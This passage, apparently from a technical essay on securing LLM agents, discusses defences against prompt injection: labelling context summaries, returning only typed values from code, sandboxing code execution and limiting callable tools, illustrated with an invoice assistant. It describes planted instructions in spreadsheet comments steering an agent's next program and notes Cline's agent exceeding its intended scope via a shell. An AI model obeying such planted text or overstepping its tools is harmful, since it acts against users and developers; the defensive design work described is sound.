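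Some developers have noticed that models act on summaries. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) quotes a note that a system called Hermes puts before each summary, telling the model to treat it as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". The note seems to be meant for old requests that the agent has already dealt with, but it might also discourage the agent from following some planted instructions. The model can still ignore the note, and experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that a text's style can affect a model more than its label does. A more dependable precaution is to leave the user's instructions and the developer's rules out of the summary and copy them word for word into each new context.

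Processing data in code can protect against planted instructions as well as field selection does, if the code returns only numbers, dates or names from a known list. The agent writes the code before it has read the output, so planted text can't influence that program. But if the code returns five rows of a spreadsheet with a comments column, any instructions in those comments reach the model and can influence the next program the agent writes.

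### Code execution is a powerful tool

That next program may do far more than a single tool call. An agent that can run code has one general-purpose tool in place of several narrow ones, and a shell can let it do more than its developers intended, as happened with Cline's agent. In *Code execution with MCP*, a short post on Anthropic's proposal, Willison (2025) says he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because he finds command-line programs more effective. That may be the right choice for an experienced programmer who watches the agent work, but it gives up the control that a short list of tools provides. Anthropic says that running code from an agent requires a secure, monitored environment with resource limits, which adds work and security considerations that direct tool calls avoid.

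Anthropic's product lets developers keep some of that control. They choose which tools the code may call, and each call still goes through the developer's program, which can refuse it. For the invoice assistant, the code could call only the two mail-reading tools. It would run in an environment without network access, stored credentials or the user's files, and return a date for the program to check. The assistant would still add the calendar entry through an ordinary call, so the rule against adding participants would still apply.
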